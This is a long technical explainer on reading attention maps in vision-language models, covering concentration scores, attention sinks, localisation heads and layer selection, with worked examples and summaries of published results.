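# Attention maps as evidence of where a vision-language model looks

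## What is an attention map in a vision-language model?

An attention map is a heatmap over an image that shows how much weight a vision-language model placed on each part of the image while processing a piece of text. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. Many papers call it a multimodal large language model (MLLM). The weights come from attention, the operation that moves information from one part of the model's input to another. Anyone with access to a model's internals can colour the image by weight, and a viewer could easily take the bright part to be where the model looked for its answer.

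Researchers disagree about how far that reading holds, partly because no VLM has a single attention map. A VLM computes hundreds or thousands of sets of attention weights for every word it processes, and a researcher has to pick some of them, average them and draw the result. Closed commercial models do not expose attention through their interfaces, so almost all the evidence concerns open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with roughly 2 to 32 billion parameters.

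### From image to answer

Suppose a vision-language model is given a photograph of a street and asked, "What is the name of this street?" *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) describes how four open models get from such an input to an answer: LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. The model cuts the photograph into a grid of non-overlapping patches. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The encoder is itself a transformer, a stack of layers in which the pieces of the input exchange information through attention. A connector then converts the encoder's vectors into the format of the language model's word vectors, and these converted vectors are the image tokens.

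The image tokens and the question's tokens (words or pieces of words) form one sequence, with a starting token where the answer begins. Each layer of the language model updates every token's vector. The model then uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The type of connector determines how easily an attention map can be overlaid on the image. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small feed-forward network that converts each patch vector separately, so each image token corresponds to one patch. The other three models use a transformer, which condenses the patches into a fixed number of image tokens. Each of these tokens may draw on the whole image, and none corresponds to a specific location.

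In most current VLMs the language model is causal, so a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If the image comes before the question, the image tokens cannot attend to the question. (InstructBLIP is a partial exception because its connector also receives the instruction.) The question then affects how the model uses the image only when later text tokens attend to the image tokens, so a map meant to show what the model attended to *for this question* starts from text tokens.

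### The attention formula

Each layer computes several attention patterns in parallel, one per head. In the notation of Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, slightly simplified, a head computes for token $i$

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j)$$

Here $q_i$ is a query vector made from token $i$, $k_j$ is a key vector made from token $j$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. The dot product is large when the two vectors match. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights $\alpha_{i,j}$ that sum to 1 over all the tokens that token $i$ can attend to, including text tokens. The output $y_i$ is the sum of the vectors $f(x_j)$, each weighted by $\alpha_{i,j}$, where $f$ turns token $j$ into a value vector and applies one further matrix.

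An attention map contains only the weights. To make one, a researcher chooses one or more text tokens as $i$ and keeps the entries where $j$ is an image token. The chosen words are the query text. This differs from the query vector $q_i$, which every token has in every head, whether or not anyone examines its attention. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a single text token has 1,024 maps.

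### From weights to a heatmap

Published methods for making attention maps differ at nearly every step, beginning with which text tokens they use. Zhang and colleagues use the attention of the starting answer token. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) shows maps from the answer itself, such as the token "3" that Qwen2.5-VL-7B outputs when it counts a dog's legs. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ConFoThinking*, average over a set of text tokens, such as the question together with the reasoning the model has generated. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, draw a separate map for each token of the answer.

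The model predicts each token from the position just before it, so the attention weights that helped it choose "3" are in the row for the preceding position. The row for "3" itself is computed only after the model has chosen "3" and taken it as input. A map made from the answer word's own row can therefore show attention that had no part in choosing that word.

Most methods combine the heads by taking a plain average, which is convenient but can hide one head's strong attention to a region. If one head out of 32 puts 0.5 of its attention on the street sign and the other 31 each put 0.01 there, the average is about 0.025, and the sign may look faint on the map.

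Papers agree even less on which layers to use. *Vision Language Models are Biased* takes its main maps from the last layer. Zhang and colleagues keep each layer separate, while Hutchinson and colleagues aggregate over all layers and heads. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a sum over a chosen range of layers, in which each weight is first multiplied by the positive part of its gradient, which measures how much the output would rise if that weight rose slightly. The choice matters because, as Wu and colleagues found, the layer that concentrates most on the relevant region varies from one example to the next.

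When each image token represents one patch, the researcher draws the map by colouring each patch according to its token's weight. The map can be no finer than the patch grid, however smooth it looks when plotted. With a transformer connector, the researcher also needs the weights from each image token to the patches, and multiplies the two sets together. Zhang and colleagues do this for every pairing of a language-model layer with a connector layer. InstructBLIP has 32 language-model layers and 6 connector layers, so this gives 192 maps after averaging over heads.

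Plotting code commonly rescales an attention map's weights before assigning colours, so the top patch is red whether it received 0.3 of the attention or 0.003. You therefore can't tell from two heatmaps which image drew more attention overall. Some patches, called visual attention sinks, also draw high attention whatever the text is. To reduce their effect, Zhang and colleagues divide the map, patch by patch, by the map for a generic instruction on the same image, "Write a general description of the image." They call the result relative attention.

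### The concentration score

A heatmap that looks right is weak evidence. To get a number, researchers compare the map with a target region, the part of the image that human annotators marked as containing the evidence for the answer. The annotation is usually a rectangle in pixels, which researchers must first convert to a set of patches. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) counts every patch that the rectangle touches. This can make the target region much larger than a small object. For example, a sign smaller than one patch has a target region of four patches if it sits where four patches meet.

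Wu and colleagues then take the average attention per image token inside the region and divide it by the average over the whole image:

$$s(R) = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p \in R} \bar a_p}{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{p \in I} \bar a_p}$$

The concentration score measures attention to a region $R$ of the image. $I$ is the set of all image tokens, and $\bar a_p$ is the attention to image token $p$ in one layer, averaged over heads and over the tokens of the query text. A score of 1 means that the region gets no more than its share of attention.

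Suppose the street photograph yields only 16 image tokens, in a grid of four by four, and the sign covers two of them. A text token spends 0.10 of its attention on the image and the other 0.90 on text. Of the 0.10, the two sign tokens receive 0.03. The score is

$$\frac{0.03/2}{0.10/16} = \frac{0.015}{0.00625} = 2.4$$

Each sign token thus gets 2.4 times as much attention as the average image token, while the sign as a whole gets 3% of the text token's attention. A paper that reports only the 2.4 score omits the 3%. The score would be the same if the image had received 0.01 of the text token's attention and the sign 0.003.

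The maximum score also depends on the size of the region. When all the attention to the image falls on the target, the score equals the number of image tokens divided by the number of target tokens, which here is 8. A target of eight tokens in the same image could never score above 2, so comparing scores between small and large objects is risky unless the comparison allows for size. Zhang and colleagues use a related ratio that compares the target box with the average of all boxes of the same size on the image, but its maximum depends on size in much the same way.

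### Why a weight is not a contribution

An attention map shows the weight a head gives each patch, but not the vector $f(x_j)$ which that weight multiplies. One patch can therefore look brighter on the heatmap than another that adds more to the output. Suppose a head gives the first patch a weight of 0.6, and its vector has length 0.1. The patch adds a vector of length 0.06 to the output. If the second patch has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 3, it adds a vector of length 0.3, which is five times as long.

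To check whether real models behave like this, Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a text model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and compared the raw weights with the lengths of the weighted vectors. The separator token that marks the end of a paragraph received very large weights but contributed little, because the heads that weighted it most tended to give it short vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length). For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, and vector lengths typically stayed within about 22% of their mean. The error is therefore severe for a few special tokens and moderate for most others, which is less alarming than the constructed example suggests. The correction does not remove every large imbalance in VLMs. When Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024) applied it to the last text token in *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*,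 the first five tokens of the sequence still scored far above the rest.

Length also leaves out direction. A patch can add a long vector that pushes the model away from the answer it gives, and because attention weights are always positive, they don't show whether a patch supports the answer or opposes it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, found that in many cases, removing the most attended tenth of the image regions made an older visual question-answering model more confident in its original answer. Raw attention did worst among the explanation methods they compared, and multiplying attention by its gradient helped a good deal.

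Attention maps are also harder to interpret in later layers, because the vector at a patch's position no longer describes that patch alone. Suppose a text token puts 0.8 of its attention on the token for patch A, but earlier layers have already made A's vector a mix of 40% A and 60% B. Then B contributes 0.48 of what the text token receives and A contributes 0.32, but the heatmap highlights A. In a VLM, the mixing starts before the language model, because the vision encoder's layers also pass information between patches.

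Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this matters in a small six-layer text transformer, which they trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn, ranked the words by how much the prediction changed, and compared that ranking with the ranking by attention. The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, fell to 0.10, −0.11 and −0.09 in the next three, and was 0.29 in the last.

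Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the mixing back to the input. Each layer adds its attention output to the vector it received, so each token keeps some of its own earlier information. Rollout represents this by averaging the attention matrix $W$ with the identity matrix, $A = 0.5W + 0.5I$. It then multiplies the matrices $A$ of all the layers. With rollout, the last-layer correlation rose to 0.71.

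On a second model, however, a compressed BERT fine-tuned to classify sentiment, neither raw attention nor rollout scored above 0.13 against a gradient-based ranking. Rollout also assumes an equal split between a token's old vector and its new input, and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out that this assumption is unjustified. Abnar and Zuidema themselves warn that in causal models, rollout is biased towards the earliest tokens unless corrected, and in many VLMs those are the image tokens.

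### The 2019 debate over text models

Most of these worries first became a serious dispute in three 2019 papers about text classifiers, which VLM researchers still cite. The classifiers were mainly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary. An attention layer on top weighted the words before the final decision.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should give a different prediction. To test the first condition, they compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, using texts ranging from film reviews to hospital discharge notes. The average rank correlation with gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47 for the recurrent models (1 would be perfect agreement), and between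 0.48 and 0.84 for a much simpler model that processes each word separately before attention.

On the second point, they shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. Very often they found such weights. In one negative review, the model's attention fell on "waste", but moving it to "was" while keeping the rest of the model fixed produced the same score. There were exceptions. For example, when the model found signs of diabetes in a patient's notes, moving attention away from a few telling words did change the prediction.

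Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention ranks the vectors entering the attention layer, rather than the original words, by their importance to the decision. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the decision changed. For comparison, they did the same with a random weight. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing the random one. But in 84 to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed their main model's decision.

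They then removed items from the top of a ranking down until the model's decision changed. In every model where words exchanged information before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. When they removed that earlier exchange, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. The results of both papers therefore suggest the same cause, the mixing of information between words before attention weighs them.

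The reply came within months. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations and attacked the swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention with parameters that it learned together with everything else, they argued, so pasting in foreign weights one document at a time does not show that any real model would attend that way. Nor does the existence of another explanation make the original one false. They proposed four tests:

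- They froze attention to equal weights. On news topics the models lost almost nothing, so those datasets could not settle the question either way; on the diabetes notes the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the same model from different random starting points, to learn how much attention varies anyway. On one sentiment dataset it hardly varied, while on diabetes notes without the diagnosis it varied a lot.
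- They gave the attention weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews this model scored 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with the original model's weights.
- They trained a complete second model to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found by editing single documents. In the simple model, the second model's weights scored only 0.700 on film reviews.

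These papers support narrower conclusions than their titles suggest. Trained attention carries information about which words matter, since it helped the simple model, but it ranks their importance poorly once the model has mixed information between words. A model can also sometimes make the same predictions with quite different weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should concern anyone who wants the one true explanation of a decision. They distinguish *plausible* explanations, which make sense to a person, from *faithful* ones, which reflect what drove the output. Later work has not settled the debate, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides rely mainly on experiments.

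It is less certain how far these findings apply to VLMs than the citations suggest. All three papers studied small classifiers with one or two layers of attention, and Serrano and Smith explicitly left open whether their results hold for multi-head and self-attention. The percentages do not transfer to VLMs, but the diagnosis probably does, if anything more strongly, because a VLM has mixed its tokens dozens of times by its middle layers.

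### Three claims a map may have to support

"The map shows where the model looked" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Localisation is the claim that the map falls on the target region. Checking it requires a human annotation and a measure such as the concentration score, but not the model's answer. Localisation can hold even when the region doesn't affect the answer. For example, a model might attend to the legs of a three-legged dog, answer "four" because dogs have four legs, and give the same answer with the legs hidden. *Vision Language Models are Biased* reports the first part of this pattern, wrong answers despite attention to the right details, for altered animals, flags and car logos.

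An attention map is faithful if the model's answer depends on the region the map marks, wherever that region is. Testing this requires an intervention, such as hiding the marked patches to see whether the answer changes (a deletion test). Suppose a model names the city in a street photograph from the colour of a bus, and the map marks the bus, but annotators marked the street sign. If hiding the bus changes the answer, the map is faithful but badly localised. If the map also looks the same for right and wrong guesses, it can't be used to detect errors. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports a similar result for three VLMs of 3 to 7 billion parameters, in which attention was causally necessary for the answers but its spatial pattern had almost no correlation with whether they were correct.

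The third claim is that the map is a reliability signal, meaning that its shape helps predict whether the answer is correct. This is a statistical claim about many answers with known outcomes, so no single heatmap can support it. This claim, too, could be true even if the other two were false. For example, a model might attend to an empty patch of sky whenever it is about to answer incorrectly. The sky contains no evidence, and hiding it would not change the answer, but someone who had noticed the pattern could use it to catch mistakes.

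## Why do irrelevant parts of the image receive high attention?

In many attention maps, some of the brightest patches have nothing to do with the question. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) drew maps from different words of the text that LLaVA-1.5-7B was processing. The maps for "knife" and "cup" had the same bright patches, in parts of the picture unrelated to either word. Such patches are called visual attention sinks, a name that comes from text models, where full stops, line breaks and the special token that marks the start of the input also draw large attention weights while carrying little meaning.

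### Detecting a sink

Because the bright patches stay in place when the text changes, Kang and colleagues looked for the cause in the patches themselves. They examined the hidden states, the vectors that represent each token between layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, two of the 4,096 entries in a hidden state (1415 and 2533) had extremely large values for sinks but not for relevant bright patches. The same two entries have extreme values for the start-of-sequence token, and for the start token of LLaMA-2, the text model from which LLaVA-1.5-7B descends. This suggests that the VLM inherited its sinks from the language model. In other model families, the extreme values are in different entries (458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B).

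The detection rule measures how far these entries stand out:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x[k]^2}}$$

Here $x$ is a token's hidden state as it enters a layer, $D$ is the number of entries in $x$, and $D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of known sink positions. The denominator is the root mean square of the entries, a measure of their typical size. A token counts as a sink if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20. In a vector of 4,096 entries, one entry must then account for at least about 10% of the squared length, compared with 0.02% if all entries were the same size.

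Kang and colleagues chose the threshold after plotting $\phi$ against attention for 100 questions. The image tokens with high attention fell into two separate groups, one with low values of $\phi$ and one with high. The rule itself doesn't use attention, so it also flags some tokens that receive little attention.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the extreme values appear in the second layer and persist to the last. Kang and colleagues leave open how the model comes to treat some patches as sinks and not others. Most sinks lie in the background, but so do most patches. On Pascal-VOC images, where human annotators have outlined the objects, 90.5% of sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. On MS-COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. A viewer therefore can't identify sinks by eye. Nearly one in ten sinks on Pascal-VOC lay on a labelled object, where it would make a map look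 well localised and raise the concentration score for the wrong reason.

### What a model loses without its sinks

Kang and colleagues tested whether the model's answers depend on the sinks by blocking every text token from attending to them. They set the sinks' attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero and redistributes the attention among the remaining tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B did about as well as before on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered its score significantly.

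The random control was not quite a fair match, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. They drew a new random set of tokens at each layer, whereas sinks largely stay in the same positions. With eight tokens per layer, for example, the control would affect about 200 of the model's 576 patches over 32 layers, most of them only once. Forcing weights to zero also puts the model in a state that never occurred in its training. A second measurement avoids both problems because it does not alter the model. The weighted vectors that sinks added to the text tokens were much shorter on average than those of other image tokens, as Kobayashi and colleagues had found for separator tokens in BERT.

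The softmax may explain why a model puts so much weight on tokens that contribute so little. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to add, and a token with a short value vector can take the weight with almost no effect on the output. In one example, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, removed the visual sinks, which had held 0.053 of the attention. The weight on the text sinks then rose by 0.051, so nearly all of the visual sinks' weight had moved there.

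To test this explanation more directly, they blocked all attention from text to image in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Accuracy on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, fell from 61.95% to 57.41%. When they restored the attention but moved all of it onto a single image token, accuracy returned to 61.98%. With three other choices of token, it was between 61.55% and 61.83%. These early layers evidently needed an image token to absorb the attention weight, but the choice of token made little difference.

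Kang and colleagues also developed Visual Attention Redistribution, a method that reassigns some of the sinks' attention while the model runs. It changes the weights only in what they call image-centric heads. For a given text token, such a head must place at least 0.2 of its attention on the image, and at least 50%, 80% or 90% of that (depending on the type of task) on patches that are not sinks. The method takes 60% of the weight from every sink, including those in the text, and divides it among the other image tokens in proportion to the weight they already have.

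Suppose a head gives 0.40 of its attention to the start-of-sequence token, 0.05 to visual sinks, 0.25 to other patches and 0.30 to other text. The method moves 0.27 from the start-of-sequence token and visual sinks to the other patches, raising their combined attention from 0.25 to 0.52. Each patch's attention roughly doubles, and their ranking stays the same. The method can therefore strengthen a head's attention to the right patch but cannot correct a head that attends most to the wrong one.

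All six models that Kang and colleagues tested improved on every benchmark, usually by a small amount. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 84.8% to 85.9% on POPE and from 62.0% to 63.5% on GQA. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since they chose the settings using a random tenth of the questions in some of the benchmarks. When they redistributed attention in all heads instead of only the selected ones, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks tested. A model apparently does not need the information in its visual sinks, but moving the weight from sinks to image content disrupts many of its heads.

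### Which bright patches follow the question

Sinks dominate some layers more than others. Fan and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B different instructions about the same image, such as "What color is the dog?" and "Is there any scooter?", and compared the attention maps. The brightest patches stayed in the same places in shallow and deep layers, but in middle layers they moved to the areas relevant to the instruction.

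These maps were examples rather than a count over a dataset, but masking experiments support the same conclusion. When Fan and colleagues masked the most attended tenth of the image tokens in the first two layers, accuracy on GQA stayed at 62.0%. Masking the most attended tenth in layers 9 to 15 lowered accuracy from 61.95% to 54.09%, while masking the least attended tenth there left it at 61.93%, so the most attended tokens in those layers held information that the answers needed. Moving all the image attention onto one token was harmless in the first two layers but reduced accuracy to 49.42% in the middle layers.

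Choosing a middle layer doesn't get rid of the sinks. Fan and colleagues found them in all layers, and in one example they were still among the ten most attended patches in the middle layers, alongside the relevant ones. In the first layer, the lower half of the image also receives more attention from the last input token than the upper half, probably because the model receives the patches row by row and the bottom rows come closest to the question.

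### Heads that locate objects

Averaging over heads mixes useful maps with useless ones, so another approach is to find the useful heads and ignore the rest. The same research group did this in a second paper, *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They looked for what they call localisation heads, which consistently attend to the object that a phrase describes. They used 1,000 image-phrase pairs from RefCOCO, a dataset in which each phrase refers to one object in a photograph, and read the attention of the last text token.

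The selection has three steps:

1. Add up each head's attention to the image, average the sum over the 1,000 pairs, and discard heads below a threshold (0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B). Most heads fall below it.
2. For each pair, rank the remaining heads by how compact their maps are, and note the ten most compact.
3. Count how often each head appears among those ten, and keep the heads with the highest counts for all later images.

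The measure of compactness is spatial entropy. Each patch above the map's average becomes 1 and each patch below it becomes 0. Neighbouring 1s, including diagonal neighbours, form clusters. If cluster $i$ holds a share $P_i$ of all the 1s, then

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

A map with all its bright patches in one cluster has an entropy of 0, while a map with four clusters of equal size has an entropy of $\log 4$, about 1.39. The entropy does not depend on where the clusters are, so a head that attended only to one sink in a corner could have a large sum and a low entropy, and pass both tests.

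The third step makes the method work. With a fixed set of heads, LLaVA-1.5-13B located 87.2% of objects correctly on RefCOCO, compared with 67.4% when Kang and colleagues chose the most compact heads anew for each image. When they chose the fixed set by only one of the two criteria, the model located 23.9% using attention sum and 31.3% using entropy. The selection never uses the annotated regions, yet the heads chosen more often tended to have maps that overlapped more with the annotated objects (a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model).

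Kang and colleagues needed only three heads to get a bounding box. They smoothed and added the three heads' maps, turned the sum into a black-and-white mask and drew a rectangle around it. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on the validation sets of RefCOCO and two harder variants. Shikra is a VLM trained to output boxes, and GroundVLP is the best of the earlier methods that need no such training.

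| Method | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads | 87.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three heads | 86.5 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, three heads | 73.2 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| Shikra-13B | 87.8 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| GroundVLP | 65.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 |

On a related task that requires the object's outline, the average score of ten models rose from 64.5 with one attention head to 67.1 with three, but dropped to 58.9 with five.

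These localisation results are strong, but the phrases in these datasets specify which object to find, whereas a question such as "Is it safe to cross?" requires the model to work out which part of the image matters. Kang and colleagues also tested a dataset whose descriptions require reasoning. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 49.9 on its test set, close to the 50.8 of LISA-13B, a model trained to outline objects. The maps can also reveal confusion between objects. When LLaVA-1.5-13B was asked for the third banana from the right, one of its localisation heads attended to both the third and the fourth, and the method chose the wrong one.

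### Removing heads from the model

An attention head can attend to the right object without affecting what the model writes. One way to test whether a head affects the output is to disable it and see whether the output gets worse. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) ranked PaliGemma-3B's heads by their average attention to image tokens and suppressed the highest-ranked ones. A second VLM judged whether the resulting captions and answers were accurate.

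| Heads suppressed | Accurate captions | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that removing these heads degrades the model's output. Their caption scores support this, at least for 20 heads, but their question-answering scores do not. Question answering showed no net loss even with 20 heads removed. The rise to 72% may well be chance, since a score near 70% has a standard error of 3 to 5 points with 100 to 200 samples. Question answering may have held up because many answers can be guessed from the question, while a caption has to come from the picture. The paper is also inconsistent about the head counts, since its methods section lists 5, 20 and 50.

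The ranking makes the result hard to apply to localisation heads. A head can have high average attention to the image because it attends to sinks, and suppressing it might then have little effect on the model's performance. In their work on sinks, Kang and colleagues ran an ablation that accounts for this. Blocking attention to the image in the image-centric heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered its POPE score more than blocking it in random heads, and blocking it in all the other heads left the score fairly stable. This is better evidence that some heads matter to the answer because of what they take from the image. However, the image-centric heads are not the three localisation heads. Kang and colleagues select them separately for each text token, and found more of them for "Sub", the first part of "Subway", than for the word "in".

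### What each way of cleaning a map assumes

Some methods clean the map without identifying sinks or choosing heads. Cao, Gui and Wang (2024), in *Emerging Pixel Grounding in Large Multi-Modal Models Without Grounding Supervision*, average the attention over all layers and heads for each token that the model generates, and then subtract the mean map of the whole response. If $A_i$ is the map for output token $i$ and the response has $r$ tokens, the cleaned map is

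$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i - \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} A_j$$

Suppose a response has ten tokens, one of which is "cat". A sink receives 0.004 of the attention from every token. A patch on the cat receives 0.003 from "cat" and 0.001 from each of the other tokens, which is 0.0012 on average. In the raw map for "cat", the sink is brighter than the cat's patch. Subtracting each patch's average across the ten tokens leaves the sink at 0 and the cat's patch at 0.0018.

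The subtraction works only if the unwanted pattern is stable from token to token and the wanted one changes. If all ten tokens attended equally to the cat, the subtraction would remove the cat too. For a one-token response, the formula subtracts the map from itself and leaves nothing. It therefore suits long descriptions better than short answers. Relative attention is similar but uses a generic instruction as the reference.

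In Cao and colleagues' tests, subtraction raised the share of annotated objects that the model both named and outlined correctly from 44.1% to 46.6%. They also tested 16 heads individually, spaced evenly over the layers and heads, which averaged only 18.4% and reached 34.3% at best. These low scores are compatible with the success of localisation heads, because only a handful of roughly a thousand heads are good and a sample of 16 would probably miss them.

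An isolated-patch filter is simpler still. It deletes any bright patch whose neighbours are all dark, on the premise that objects cover several adjacent patches. Spatial entropy relies on the same premise. The four approaches fail in different situations:

| Method | Assumption | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove detected sinks | Patches with extreme values at the sink positions hold nothing useful | A sink on the target object leaves a hole in it |
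| Read a few chosen heads | Heads that locate objects in the selection data also do so in the new task | The question does not name what to look for |
| Subtract the mean map | The unwanted pattern is the same for every output token | Short answers, or a response about one object |
| Delete isolated patches | The evidence covers adjacent patches and sinks do not | A small sign disappears, or two adjacent sinks remain |

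Whichever method a researcher uses, the cleaned map is partly a product of the cleaning. Take the street photograph from the previous section, with 16 image tokens, 0.10 of the attention on the image and 0.03 on the two patches of the sign. Its concentration score was 2.4. If one of the other patches is a sink that holds 0.04, removing it leaves 0.06 spread over 15 tokens, and the score becomes

$$\frac{0.03/2}{0.06/15} = 3.75$$

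The model's behavior has not changed. After mean subtraction, the score may be unusable because some patch values become negative and the average over the image can be close to zero.

For the same reason, the look of a cleaned map is a poor guide to its accuracy. A head selected for compact maps will tend to produce compact maps, whether or not they fall on the right object. Cao and colleagues get their sharp outlines by passing the brightest point of the map to a separate segmentation model, which outlines whatever lies there. When they gave that model random points as a baseline, 10.5% fell on an object of the right category, compared with 34.0% of the points from LLaVA-1.5's attention. Attention was clearly informative, but about two thirds of its points missed, and the segmentation model can draw neat outlines around those points too.

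## Which layer's attention should be read?

Even without sinks, every layer gives its own map, and the maps can disagree about which part of the image matters. Wu and colleagues measured this disagreement on the validation set of VisCoT, a collection of visual questions with annotated target regions. For each example they computed the concentration score of the target region $R$ in every layer $\ell$ and noted the peak layer, the one with the highest score:

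$$\ell^\star = \arg\max_{\ell}\, s^{(\ell)}(R)$$

The peak layer varied widely between examples. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, the most common peak was layer 22, but it accounted for only 19.3% of examples. The most common peak was also layer 22 in Qwen3-VL-4B, with 18.2%, and was layer 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 25.9%. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single fixed layer is far from optimal for many inputs, so they train the model to gather its attention in one layer.

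Layer 22 is still the peak about seven times as often as expected by chance. If the peaks were random, each of the 36 layers would get about 2.8% of them.

### What a fixed layer loses

The share of peaks doesn't tell us how badly layer 22 does on the other 80.7% of examples. It might be almost as good as the peak layer, or much worse. Suppose a model has three layers, with these concentration scores on three images:

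| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Image 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Image 3 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Average | 1.67 | 2.53 | 1.67 |

Layer B scores highest for only one image, but its score is never more than 0.5 below the best layer's. Always reading layer B gives an average score of 2.53, compared with 2.87 for reading the best layer for each image.

Now suppose layer B scored 1.5 instead of 2.5 on the first two images. The peaks would stay where they are, and layer B would still have the best average (1.87), but it would fall 1.5 short of the best layer on two of the three images. The same scatter of peaks is therefore compatible with a small loss or a large one. To tell them apart, we need the average shortfall of the fixed layer over all $N$ examples:

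$$\text{loss}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left( s_n^{(\ell_n^\star)} - s_n^{(\ell)} \right)$$

This is 0.33 for layer B in the first version and 1.0 in the second. Wu and colleagues don't report this figure. They report that layer 22 has the highest average score in Qwen3-VL-8B, so it corresponds to layer B, but that result is consistent with either version of layer B.

Even if the loss from reading one fixed layer instead of each question's peak layer were measured, it would exaggerate what a user could gain by switching layers. Finding the peak layer requires the annotated target region, which nobody has for a new question. The highest of 36 noisy scores is also high partly by chance. If all the layers were equally good and their scores varied at random, the peak would still fall on different layers for different questions, and any fixed layer would still score below the peaks on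 average, even though no method of choosing a layer could do better than the fixed one.

Small targets can reach much higher scores than large ones, so they can dominate a layer's average score. A layer chosen by that average may be the best one mainly for small targets.

### Profiling layers on annotated examples

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a few layers that work well on average in a given model, rather than the best layer for each example. They call this profiling. They took 100 annotated examples from TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in photographs, and read each layer's attention, averaged over heads, at the position where the model produces its first answer token.

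They scored each layer by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For an attention map, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patch inside the target region gets more attention than a randomly chosen patch outside it:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|I \setminus R|}\sum_{p \in R}\;\sum_{q \in I \setminus R} \mathbb{1}[a_p > a_q]$$

$a_p$ is the attention to patch $p$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A map that ranks patches at random scores 50%, and one that ranks every target patch above every non-target patch scores 100%. Liu and colleagues then kept the top tenth of each model's layers, rounded up. The last two columns of the table give the average AUROC of all layers and of the selected layers. The share of depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers.

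| Model | Layers | Selected layers | Share of depth | All | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 14, 15, 17, 19 | 44–59% | 84.0 | 92.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 13–16 | 33–40% | 86.0 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18, 22, 24 | 64–86% | 80.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 49–53, 55, 56 | 77–88% | 73.1 | 88.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 17, 19, 21, 23 | 50–68% | 65.4 | 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 35, 37, 40, 41, 47, 53, 58 | 56–94% | 69.0 | 84.7 |

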